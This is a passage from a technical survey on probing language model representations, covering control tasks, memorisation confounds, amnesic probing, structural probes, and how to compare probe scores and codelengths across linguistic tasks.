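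*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, gives a misleading ranking. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random word-class labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test there had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the random labels depend only on the word, which the encoder represents, so the encoder accounts for part of a high score on them.

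*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that random labels and random vectors are equivalent as controls, so the choice between them matters less. It recommends using either one over relying on an uncontrolled score.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to word classes in a corpus of African languages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a question outside linguistics. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.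 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, which suggests that they detected more than position. Researchers thus choose a control to test for a particular shortcut, which for most token-level tasks is recognising the word.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection. They define the information that a vector R carries about a label T as the uncertainty it removes:

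I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

From this definition they derive that an encoder adds nothing:

1. Processing data can lose information about a label but can't create any. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.
2. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. The vectors therefore contain at most as much information about the label as the sentence does: I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
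3. Two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vectors. In principle, a function could recover the sentence from them, and that function can't create information either: I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)).
4. The two quantities are therefore equal.

The same holds for an untrained encoder, as long as it gives different sentences different vectors. With a perfect probe, every such encoder would receive the same score, so the score would reflect the properties of English rather than those of the encoder. There is then no difference between a vector encoding the structure and the probe learning the task. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, since a weaker one only gives a looser estimate.

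For single tokens, the argument depends on whether the encoder uses context from both directions. Each BERT vector can reflect the whole sentence, so a perfect probe could in principle recover the sentence from a single vector. In a left-to-right encoder, a token's vector can't reflect the tokens after it, so it holds less information than the sentence.

The usual reply is that probing is meant to test how easily information can be extracted, not how much there is. An encrypted letter contains everything the original does, but nobody would call encryption a form of understanding, because the reader still has to decrypt the letter. A good encoder makes the structure easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a different and reasonable aim, but they point out that nobody had defined ease well. They add that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a single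 hidden layer with enough units can represent almost any function. Ease also matters inside the model, because later layers can do only a limited amount of computation, so information in a simple form is more useful to them.

If the aim is to measure how easily a probe can extract information from an encoder, the probe's score is meaningful only alongside its size and the amount of training data. Codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, is one attempt to combine all three in a single number. Another is the number of directions in the vector space that a probe needs. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, reduced each vector to a few dimensions before passing it to a probe with a hidden layer. They looked for the smallest number of dimensions that kept accuracy within five points of the best result.

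| Vectors | Word class | Control | Dependency relation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 5 | 256 | 3 | 512 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 6 | 128 | 5 | 256 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 7 | 256 | 5 | 64 |

Probes needed fewer than ten dimensions for real labels but usually dozens or hundreds for random ones. On dependency relations at BERT's layer 8, the best control probe scored 25%, compared with 90% for the real labels. A probe that only memorised words should need about as many dimensions for real labels as for random ones, so the vectors must be organised in a way that suits word class and dependency relations. Trained word vectors have some of this organisation even without context, since probes on BERT's context-free layer needed only four dimensions for word class. Finding a word's head was an exception, with 13 dimensions for the real task at layer 8 and 12 for the control. Hernandez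 and Andreas suspect that this control, with its three possible rules, is too easy.

### Test items that memory can solve

A fair probe can still score highly on an unsuitable test. Ray Choudhury and Kalra checked 17 edge-probing datasets for test items that also occur in the training data. If "Google" is always an organisation in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test set without using any context. They removed all items that a probe could solve by exact memorisation, and compared BERT-base with a randomly initialised copy on the rest.

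The table shows accuracy with a linear probe. The scores on all items follow from the relative drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Task | Solvable by memory (%) | BERT, all items | BERT, remaining items | Random, all items | Random, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class (OntoNotes) | 98.1 | 96.5 | 81.6 | 62.1 | 17.4 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 70.5 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 50.7 | 35.8 |
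| Constituents | 45.0 | 71.7 | 62.2 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Dependencies (English Web Treebank) | 38.0 | 76.0 | 69.4 | 46.1 | 32.6 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 73.3 | 67.8 | 51.0 | 44.5 |
| Hard pronouns | 29.0 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Relations | 3.4 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 22.6 | 22.4 |

The figure for word class looks too high for the stated definition, which requires an item to have only one label throughout the training data, because common words such as "that" have several word classes. The count may instead include every test item that occurs in training with the same label.

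Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the trained encoder's advantage becomes clear once the easy items are removed, and that random encoders depend more on memory. The claim about memory is well supported for word class, where the random encoder lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy and BERT lost less than a sixth. The claim about the trained encoder's advantage needs some qualification, because BERT was already far ahead on the full test sets, and filtering barely changed its lead on constituents, semantic roles and relations.

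Earlier studies had found random encoders to be much closer to trained ones, partly because they used a different kind of random encoder. Tenney and colleagues and Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only what came after them, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the word vectors too. Trained word vectors place similar words close together, so a probe can use them to identify an unseen name as a name, which it can't do with random ones. The gap between trained and fully random encoders on the filtered items therefore shows that training matters, but some of the benefit may come from the word vectors and not from context. A lexical baseline on the same items would separate the two.

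### Guessing the inference label from half the input

Inference data have a different weakness. A classifier can exploit the crowd workers' writing habits by reading only the hypothesis. Ray Choudhury and Kalra cite Gururangan and colleagues (2018) for the finding that a negation in the premise strongly predicts "contradiction" in the Stanford corpus, but the negation must be in the hypothesis for the shortcut to work. Each premise occurs with all three labels, so its wording can't favour any of them.

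In the violin example, "The woman is asleep" is a likely contradiction even without the caption. Photos of people mostly show them doing things, and a worker who needs a false statement can easily write that they are doing nothing. A probe can learn that "asleep", "nobody" and "not" tend to accompany contradictions. The nine-task suite repeats the pair's label on every token, so the probe can predict a contradiction from the word "asleep" itself.

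An inference score above the one-in-three guessing rate is poor evidence that the encoder compared the two sentences, because the probe may be recognising telltale words in the hypothesis. A random encoder is only a partial check, since the probe could still recognise those words. A better baseline would train the same probe on vectors from the hypothesis encoded alone. Only an improvement over that baseline when the premise is added would suggest that the encoder had related the two sentences.

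### Distance and depth in the English Web Treebank

A high average can also conceal failures on the items that matter most. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, studied this with structural probes, which try to recover a sentence's whole dependency tree. A structural probe learns a matrix B such that the squared distance between two transformed vectors matches the number of links between the words in the tree:

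distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The researcher then joins all the words using the set of links with the shortest total length and counts how many of those links are in the annotated tree. Unlike an edge probe, this method isn't given the correct head.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained such probes on the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained a variant, the polar probe, that predicts the direction and label of each link. The probes were less accurate when the linked words were further apart or the link was deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probe did about as well as the same calculation on the raw vectors. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were.

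In ordinary text, distant words also tend to occur in complicated sentences. In a test on 80,000 controlled sentences, generated to separate the effects of distance and nesting depth, distance had the stronger effect. Some sentences had adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences with clauses nested inside one another, the probe most easily found the innermost subject and verb, which are the deepest pair but also the closest.

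When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The owner of the factory smiles", the probe tended to wrongly link the verb to the nearer noun as well as to the subject. BERT-large, which uses context from both directions, did somewhat better. Errors were more common when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so that either could agree with the verb.

By contrast, Tenney and colleagues found that accuracy in naming relations with ELMo was only seven points lower when eight words intervened. The encoders and the tasks both differ, because the structural probe had to find the links itself. Most dependencies in running text are short, so a probe can achieve a good average score for finding links by linking mostly neighbouring words.

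Diego-Simón and colleagues can't tell whether the models cause the errors. The probe may have learned to prefer links between adjacent words from its training treebank, which is full of them. The encoder may also represent trees in a form that no linear matrix can recover. Despite the errors, the trained probes did much better than a word-distance baseline, so they captured more than proximity.

### Removing a property and watching the output

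Even a perfect score on a perfect test would leave open whether the model uses the information. The direct approach is to take the information away. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as word class, from the contextual vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that the directions this classifier used disappear.
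3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too. Stop when no classifier does more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing any directions could harm the model, so they also removed the same number of random ones. Only damage beyond what the random removal caused counts as evidence that BERT uses the property. The table shows the results when the input included the word BERT had to predict.

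| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | Without the property | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Word class, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Word class, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
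| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for word class, where removing the property harmed word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Probes for phrase boundaries scored well above the roughly 59% expected from guessing, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the output.

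Elazar and colleagues also count dependency relations among the properties that BERT uses, but their evidence for this is weak. When the word to be predicted was visible, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was almost as destructive. When they hid the word, as in BERT's own training, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% in both cases, because nothing was left of the vectors. They also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. In the visible-word setting, this restored accuracy to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency relations, which reached only 73.8%, so removing dependency relations must have removed other information too.

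Across the six properties, probe accuracy was unrelated to the damage from removing the property. This can't establish that the two are independent in general, because there are only six data points and the number of directions removed differed so much between properties. But the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property at the output.

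Later work has made the removal more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure with two newer ones, which remove the target property more completely, distort the remaining vector less, and pass the comparison with random removal in two settings. Hernandez and Andreas likewise report that specific linear changes to BERT's last layer narrowly impair its handling of agreement between nouns and verbs. This is better evidence that the model uses a property than the effect of wiping out most of the vector, because the damage is confined to the behaviour the property should affect.

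Researchers can also change a property instead of deleting it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes properties that should determine the next word from those that shouldn't. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should agree with "keys", not "cabinet". A probe may well read the grammatical number of both nouns from the vectors. If switching "keys" from plural to singular makes the model assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are", and switching the number of "cabinet" has no effect, the model uses the number of "keys", not "cabinet", to choose the verb.

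### Comparing probe scores with performance

Intervening in a model takes effort, and researchers often simply expect an encoder with better probe scores to do better at tasks that need the same knowledge. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested this on question-answering models, where fine-tuning had hardly changed the edge-probing scores. They also fine-tuned BERT-base on data in which they had replaced the correct answers with random noun phrases from the text. Scores are F1.

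| Training | Question answering | Semantic roles | Coreference | Word class | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| SQuAD with random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA with random answers | 12.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

Question-answering performance collapsed, while the probe scores fell by less than six points. The encoder could evidently retain most of what the probes measure and still be useless for question answering. This doesn't show that a working question-answering model ignores grammar, since grammar may be necessary but not sufficient. The coreference probe was insensitive partly because its test had too many negative pairs, which hid a real improvement.

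In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison with 32 openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained two kinds of structural probe and a third syntactic probe that identifies each word's head. They then measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair the higher probability. The pairs came from BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena.

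The two measures could correlate simply because some models have better vectors for every purpose. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that involves no syntax. It receives pairs of words from the same word class and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which depends only on the words.

None of the syntactic probes predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. The best of them accounted for about 5% of the differences between models, which wasn't statistically significant, and the head probe accounted for none. Of the 13 phenomena, only the agreement of pronouns such as "themselves" with their antecedents showed a significant relation to the syntactic probes, and only to the two structural ones. The control probe, just as unexpectedly, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which are unrelated to what it learned. Because there were so many comparisons, Agarwal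 and colleagues think the pronoun result may be due to chance.

They also looked at individual sentences. To choose the right verb form, a model presumably needs the link between the verb and its subject. On four especially difficult sets of pairs, they checked whether the probe had found this link in the sentences where the model made the right choice. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Likewise, only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right.

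These results are a serious problem for anyone who uses probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability. They are less decisive about whether models use syntax. If all 32 models represent trees well enough for BLiMP's mostly short sentences, small differences in probe accuracy needn't affect the models' choices. A link missing from a predicted tree may also be the probe's error, for the reasons Diego-Simón and colleagues describe. Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter any vectors and make no causal claim. They recommend testing behaviour directly to find out what a model can do.

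### Predicting the vectors from the annotations

A property can be easy to read from a vector and still make up very little of it. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure the size of the contribution by reversing the probe. Their encoding probe takes a description of a word as input and predicts the encoder's vector. The measure of error is the share of variation in the vectors that the prediction leaves unexplained:

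unexplained variance = 1 − R²

The probe is fit with all available features and then refit without one group. The increase in unexplained variance measures what that group contributes beyond the others. If grammatical labels only repeated information already in the words, removing them would not increase the unexplained variance.

For BERT-base, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 subwords from transcribed audiobooks. They represented the words with context-free fastText vectors, and their syntactic features included each word's class, its dependency relation and its depth in the tree. Removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features made the prediction worse at every layer, and removing the word vectors had the larger effect. They conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words explain, which directly supports the claim that probe scores reflect more than word identity.

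The syntactic group also contains the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives positions as part of its input, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax could come from position and length alone. The comparison between words and syntax is also uncertain because a richer set of features can explain more variation. Shen and colleagues advise caution about the ranking.

Their clearest example of the difference between what a probe can read from a vector and what contributes much to it comes from speech. They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a model that processes audio, to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in the top layers well above chance. Yet removing speech sounds from the encoding probe barely changed its error, whereas removing the speaker's identity left almost all the variation unexplained. The ordinary probe's result alone would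 show that these layers encode speech sounds, but not how small their contribution is. The encoding probe measures that contribution, but it still relies on correlations, and a small part of a vector can matter a lot if later computations depend on it.

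## Putting scores from different tasks on one scale

An encoder whose probes score 95 on word class and 90 on coreference, roughly what BERT-base achieved in edge probing, does not necessarily hold more information about word class, even if both probes have passed every check for memorisation and shortcuts. The tasks differ in their classes, training data, texts and annotation guidelines, and each of these can change a score while the encoder stays the same.

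### The number and balance of classes

In edge probing, a part-of-speech probe chooses among 48 classes, so random guessing is right about 2% of the time. A coreference probe chooses between two, and a probe that always predicts "no" is right for 78% of the test pairs. An accuracy of 90% would be about 88 points above random guessing on part of speech, but only 12 points above always predicting "no" on coreference.

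F1 handles this differently depending on how researchers average it. For one class, precision is the share of the probe's answers that are right, recall is the share of the true cases that the probe finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes before computing a single F1. If every token has exactly one label and all classes are included, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because each error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another.

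Take 1,000 tokens, of which 900 are outside any entity and 25 belong to each of four entity classes. A probe that always answers "outside" gets these scores:

| Class | Tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 900 | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Each entity class | 25 | no answers | 0% | 0% |

Suppose one of five labels covers 90% of the tokens, and a probe predicts that label every time. Its micro-F1 is 90%, but its macro-F1 is about 19%, because its 94.7% F1 on the common label is averaged with four zeros. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose macro-F1 for this reason. Most labels in their entity and question-answering data are "outside", and probes score above 95% F1 on that label, so micro-F1 would look high even if a probe found no names or answers.

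A third convention, which jiant uses for coreference, excludes the "outside" or negative class from the calculation. The probe in the example then scores 0, so the same predictions can score 90, 19 or 0 depending on the convention.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because a few errors on a rare class can lower it sharply. Suppose the four entity classes have 40, 30, 25 and 5 tokens, and a probe labels everything correctly except the last five, which it calls "outside". Micro-F1 is 99.5% and macro-F1 is 80%. The macro-F1 for always choosing the most common class also varies between tasks. The entity task has 37 classes when the beginning and inside of 18 types of name have separate labels, and a probe that always answers "outside" scores below 3%. On the two-class coreference task in the nine-task suite, always choosing the most common class scores just under 50%.

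### Training data and genre

The word-class probe in edge probing learns from 2.1 million labelled words, or about 43,000 per class. The relation probe learns from 6,851 examples, or about 360 per class. A lower score on relations may partly reflect this smaller training set. Researchers can test this by training every probe on several smaller samples and plotting the scores against sample size. If the relation curve is still rising at 6,851 examples, the final score understates what a probe could extract from the vectors.

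Matching the number of examples helps, but it doesn't make the tasks equal. If 6,851 examples were spread over 48 word classes, each class would have about 143 on average, and some classes would be missing.

Genre also affects scores. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained probes for word class, entities and coreference on the newswire, broadcast news and magazine parts of OntoNotes, and tested them on conversations, telephone calls and web text. They also tested their dependency and sentiment probes on tweets. Scores were generally lower on the unfamiliar texts. The experiment measures the effect of a mismatch between training and test text, so it doesn't show that conversation is harder to analyse than news. Showing that would require training and testing separately within each genre. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious when comparing word class with dependencies, because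 the dependency data in both suites come from a different corpus.

### Given spans

Edge probing supplies the spans, which makes no difference for word class, where every word is an item, but removes much of the work for coreference. Suppose a system that starts from raw text finds each mention with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It then finds both mentions in 81% of coreferring pairs. If it judges 90% of those pairs correctly, it recovers only 73% of the links. A probe that judges pairs equally well would score 90% on the same links, because it receives both mentions. Unlike a score of 95 on word class, a score of 90 on coreference therefore measures only the last step of the task.

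### The annotation scheme

Even a single level of language can be labeled in more than one way. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three schemes for semantic roles on the same sentences. PropBank has a few numbered roles. VerbNet has about 30 named roles that apply to all verbs. FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe and defines roles for each situation. The paper tested a multilingual version of BERT with a linear probe that takes one vector for the verb and one for the argument. The table shows the paper's results, along with an example added here.

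| Scheme | *Nokia* in "Nokia sold the factory" | *Nokia* in "Nokia bought the factory" | English: labels | English: accuracy | German: labels | German: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | ARG0 | ARG0 | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | Agent | Agent | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | Seller | Buyer | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

In English, accuracy falls only from 96% with PropBank's five labels to 92% with 189 labels. Ranking by accuracy would put PropBank first, even though the 189-label task requires many more distinctions. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the lower German scores to a lack of training data, since the German corpus has 5,500 arguments and the English one has 23,900. This is plausible, but the German schemes also have more labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of corpus size. On dependencies, the probes scored 95% in both languages, although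 the German data were only a fifth as large.

The scheme also changed which layers the probes weighted most. For the argument, all three probes gave most weight to roughly the same layers as a dependency probe. For the verb, the English PropBank probe again resembled the dependency probe, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes gave more weight to lower layers, as did probes for a word's form and dictionary entry. This fits the design of VerbNet and FrameNet, which assign roles according to groups of verbs, so identifying the verb helps the probe. Researchers who used only PropBank would conclude that semantic roles depend on the same layers as syntax.

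In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the other two. The German labels come from a corpus that annotators had marked with FrameNet frames, and the numbered roles are consistent within each frame rather than across all verbs. The probing task can therefore differ between two corpora even when their annotation schemes have the same name.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also predicted 11 proto-role properties as ratings and measured the mean squared error, which ranged from 0.47 for whether a participant is sentient to 1.29 for whether it exists as a physical object. A property whose ratings barely vary produces small errors even if the probe always predicts the average, so these errors don't show which properties BERT encodes better.

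A scheme can also be silent about a distinction that an encoder makes. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on the English Web Treebank to predict how many dependency links separate two words. They then applied these probes, without further training, to sentences designed around a different theory of syntax, Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program. The encoders were 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each of the 1,000 items had three versions:

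- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In the parse that Chen and Chin assume, "him" or "he" is one link away from the second verb in all three versions. A probe that recovered only treebank distances should predict the same distance for all three. Yet in most layers of all 13 models, the predicted distance was larger in the second version than in the first, and smaller in the third. The differences were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with a typical distance of 2 to 3.

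The word "to" could explain the increase, since it separates the pair in the second version. It can't explain the decrease, because the two words are adjacent in the first and third versions. Chen and Chin explain the changes using phases, which the Minimalist Program treats as units that close once complete. "He" and "ate" share a clause-sized phase, while a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat" in the second version. They also assume that words in the same phase have more similar vectors, which the theory doesn't claim. In a further test, they kept the text the same but replaced the vector for a verb such as "expect" with one for a verb such as "think", and vice versa. The distance changed as predicted in both directions in 10 of the 13 models.

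Chen and Chin conclude that treebank parses give only a "lower bound" on the syntax that models encode. This is sound as a general point, since a dependency score can't cover distinctions that the scheme lacks, but the evidence for phases is weaker. They checked the assumed distances with an automatic parser rather than against the treebank's annotation. If the treebank attaches "him" to "see" and "expect" as their object, "him" is two links from "eat" while "he" is still one link from "ate". The probe could then have learned the shorter distance from its training data. Replacing the verb's vector wouldn't rule this out, because "think" doesn't take such an object.

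### Points gained and errors removed

A lexical baseline only partly solves the problem, because researchers still have to decide how to express the improvement over it. For the ELMo results of Tenney and colleagues, the table shows both the gain and the share of error removed, which is the gain divided by the difference between 100 and the baseline score.

| Task | Lexical baseline | ELMo | Gain in points | Rank | Error removed | Rank |
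|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 1 | 50% | 4= |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 | 2 | 62% | 3 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 3 | 50% | 4= |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 4 | 69% | 1 |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 5 | 35% | 7 |
| Word class | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 6 | 66% | 2 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 7 | 24% | 8 |
| Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 8 | 44% | 6 |
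| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 9 | 6% | 9 |
| Hard pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | 10 | −2% | 10 |

Word class rises from sixth place to second, because its baseline leaves only 9.6 points to gain and ELMo gains 6.3 of them. Relations drop from first to a tie for fourth. Tenney and colleagues point out the large error reductions for word class and entities, and take these as a sign that ELMo encodes information about the types of nearby words. Their conclusion that context helps more with syntax than with meaning is clearer in the second ranking, where relations are no longer on top.

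Error reduction implicitly assumes that a perfect encoder would score 100. Errors and ambiguities in the annotation make that unlikely. Suppose the highest achievable score were 98 on word class and 95 on coreference. ELMo would then have closed 83% of the gap on word class and 44% on coreference, compared with 66% and 35% in the table. Nobody knows the true ceilings, although agreement between annotators gives a rough idea.

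A weak baseline also raises both measures. On constituents, CoVe gained 25.4 points over its baseline of GloVe word vectors, which scored 56.1, and removed 58% of the error. ELMo gained 15.4 points over its own baseline and removed 50%, but its final score was three points higher than CoVe's.

### Codelength

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the fewest bits needed to send a task's labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the vectors are well organised for the task, the receiver can work out most of the labels with little help, so the message is short.

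The simplest method ignores the vectors. With n labels and K classes, this uniform code takes

L(uniform) = n log₂ K

The edge-probing training data has 2,070,382 part-of-speech labels. There are 48 classes, so each label takes 5.58 bits to encode, for a total of about 11.6 million bits. The 207,830 coreference labels take one bit each.

If Alice and Bob both had the same trained probe, they would need far fewer bits. The label yᵢ for the vector xᵢ would take −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 takes 0.01 bits, 0.5 takes one bit, and 0.01 takes 6.6 bits, so a confident mistake adds many bits. The total is the cross-entropy loss that researchers already minimise when they train a probe. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must include it in some form. Voita and Titov offer two ways of doing this.

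In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first small block of t₁ labels with the uniform code, and both then train the same probe on that block. She uses it to send the next block, after which both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i+1 | their vectors)

The sum runs over all blocks after the first, and θᵢ are the weights of the probe trained on the first i blocks. In their experiments the blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data.

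Suppose we send 1,000 labels from two classes in blocks of 100, 100 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take 32 and 59 bits, for a total of 191. With a less orderly encoder, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of 295 bits. Both probes could still reach the same final accuracy. The online code is shorter for the first encoder because its probe learned the task from fewer examples.

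The variational code sends the probe explicitly:

L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on α, a distribution over possible weights that gives more probability to values near zero. Training produces a second distribution, β, which gives a range of values for each weight. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to describe β to someone who knows only α. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions takes few bits, because Alice doesn't need to specify it precisely. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over weights θ drawn from β. Training minimises the sum, which removes every unit of the probe that takes more bits to describe than it saves in encoding the labels.

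Voita and Titov tested both codes on a control task. They trained probes with two hidden layers on ELMo's vectors to predict either word classes or random labels. These are the accuracies and variational codelengths, in kilobits (1,024 bits):

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, word class | Accuracy, random labels | Codelength, word class | Codelength, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
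| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the context-free layer, accuracy is higher for the random labels than for the real ones, but their code is 1.6 times as long because memorising a label for every word takes a large probe. On the first layer, training reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for word class, and to 272 and 260 for random labels. Across ten probe designs on the context-free layer, the random labels had higher accuracy in eight, but the real labels had shorter code in all ten. Codelength also varied less than accuracy between training runs. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second with one random seed and lower accuracy with another, but its code was shorter each time.

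Codelength is one measure of how easily a probe can extract information, whereas Pimentel and colleagues want to measure how much information there is. The two are related because the average codelength can't fall below the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the vectors are known. But when information is hard to extract, the code gets longer even though the amount of information stays the same.

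### Codelengths for seven tasks

Voita and Titov applied the method to seven edge-probing tasks, using ELMo and a copy with random weights above its trained word layer. A larger dataset needs a longer code, so they report compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the actual codelength. The table shows variational codelengths in kilobits for ELMo's first layer. The last two columns give the trained model's codelength as a percentage of each reference value.

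| Task | Uniform | Context-free | Random | Trained | Compression | % of random | % of context-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | 11,292 | 483 | 273 | 209 | 54.0 | 77 | 43 |
| Constituents | 8,873 | 1,181 | 877 | 603 | 14.7 | 69 | 51 |
| Dependencies | 1,118 | 158 | 103 | 80 | 14.0 | 78 | 51 |
| Entities | 524 | 40 | 34 | 27 | 19.3 | 79 | 68 |
| Semantic roles | 3,536 | 411 | 306 | 228 | 15.5 | 75 | 55 |
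| Coreference | 203 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 4.04 | 92 | 88 |
| Relations | 28 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 3.56 | 82 | 70 |

Compression corrects for the number of labels and classes, but not for how balanced the classes are. In the earlier example with 900 tokens outside any entity, the uniform code takes 2,322 bits. A code based only on class frequencies takes 669 bits, a compression of 3.5 without using the vectors. The same problem affects coreference, where class frequencies alone reduce the code from 1 bit per pair to about 0.75 if the training pairs are as unbalanced as the test pairs.

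The choice of reference also changes how the tasks rank by improvement. Constituents improve most over the random network, with word class third, but word class improves most over the context-free layer. Coreference improves least over both references.

Voita and Titov stress that their two codes agree, and they do on control tasks and most of these results, but the percentages can differ a lot. For coreference, the codelength with the trained network is 78% of the codelength with the random one under the online code, but 92% under the variational code. On ELMo's second layer, the two codes rank the networks differently. The variational code for coreference is longer with the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than with the random one (54.3), while the online code is shorter (55 against 65). Accuracy is also higher with the trained network (92.2% against 90.4%). Codelength results should therefore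 be reported with both codes when a task shows so little compression.

### Whether the codelength ratio solves the problem

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use the random encoder as their reference point:

codelength ratio = L(trained encoder) / L(same encoder at random initialisation)

A ratio of 100% means training has added nothing the probe can use, and a lower ratio means it has added more. The length of the uniform code cancels out because both encoders are probed on the same labels. All nine tasks can then be plotted on one axis, which isn't possible with raw codelengths.

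Scores on a shared axis still aren't comparable across tasks, because the random encoder is a stronger baseline on some tasks than on others. It scores above 60% macro-F1 on both word class and coreference. Word class has 51 classes, so a probe that always gave the same answer would score below 2%, and a score of 60% means that even random fixed word vectors carry a lot of information about word class. On coreference, 60% is only slightly better than always answering "outside".

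Three invented tasks with the same uniform code show the consequences:

| Task | Uniform | Random encoder | Trained encoder | Ratio |
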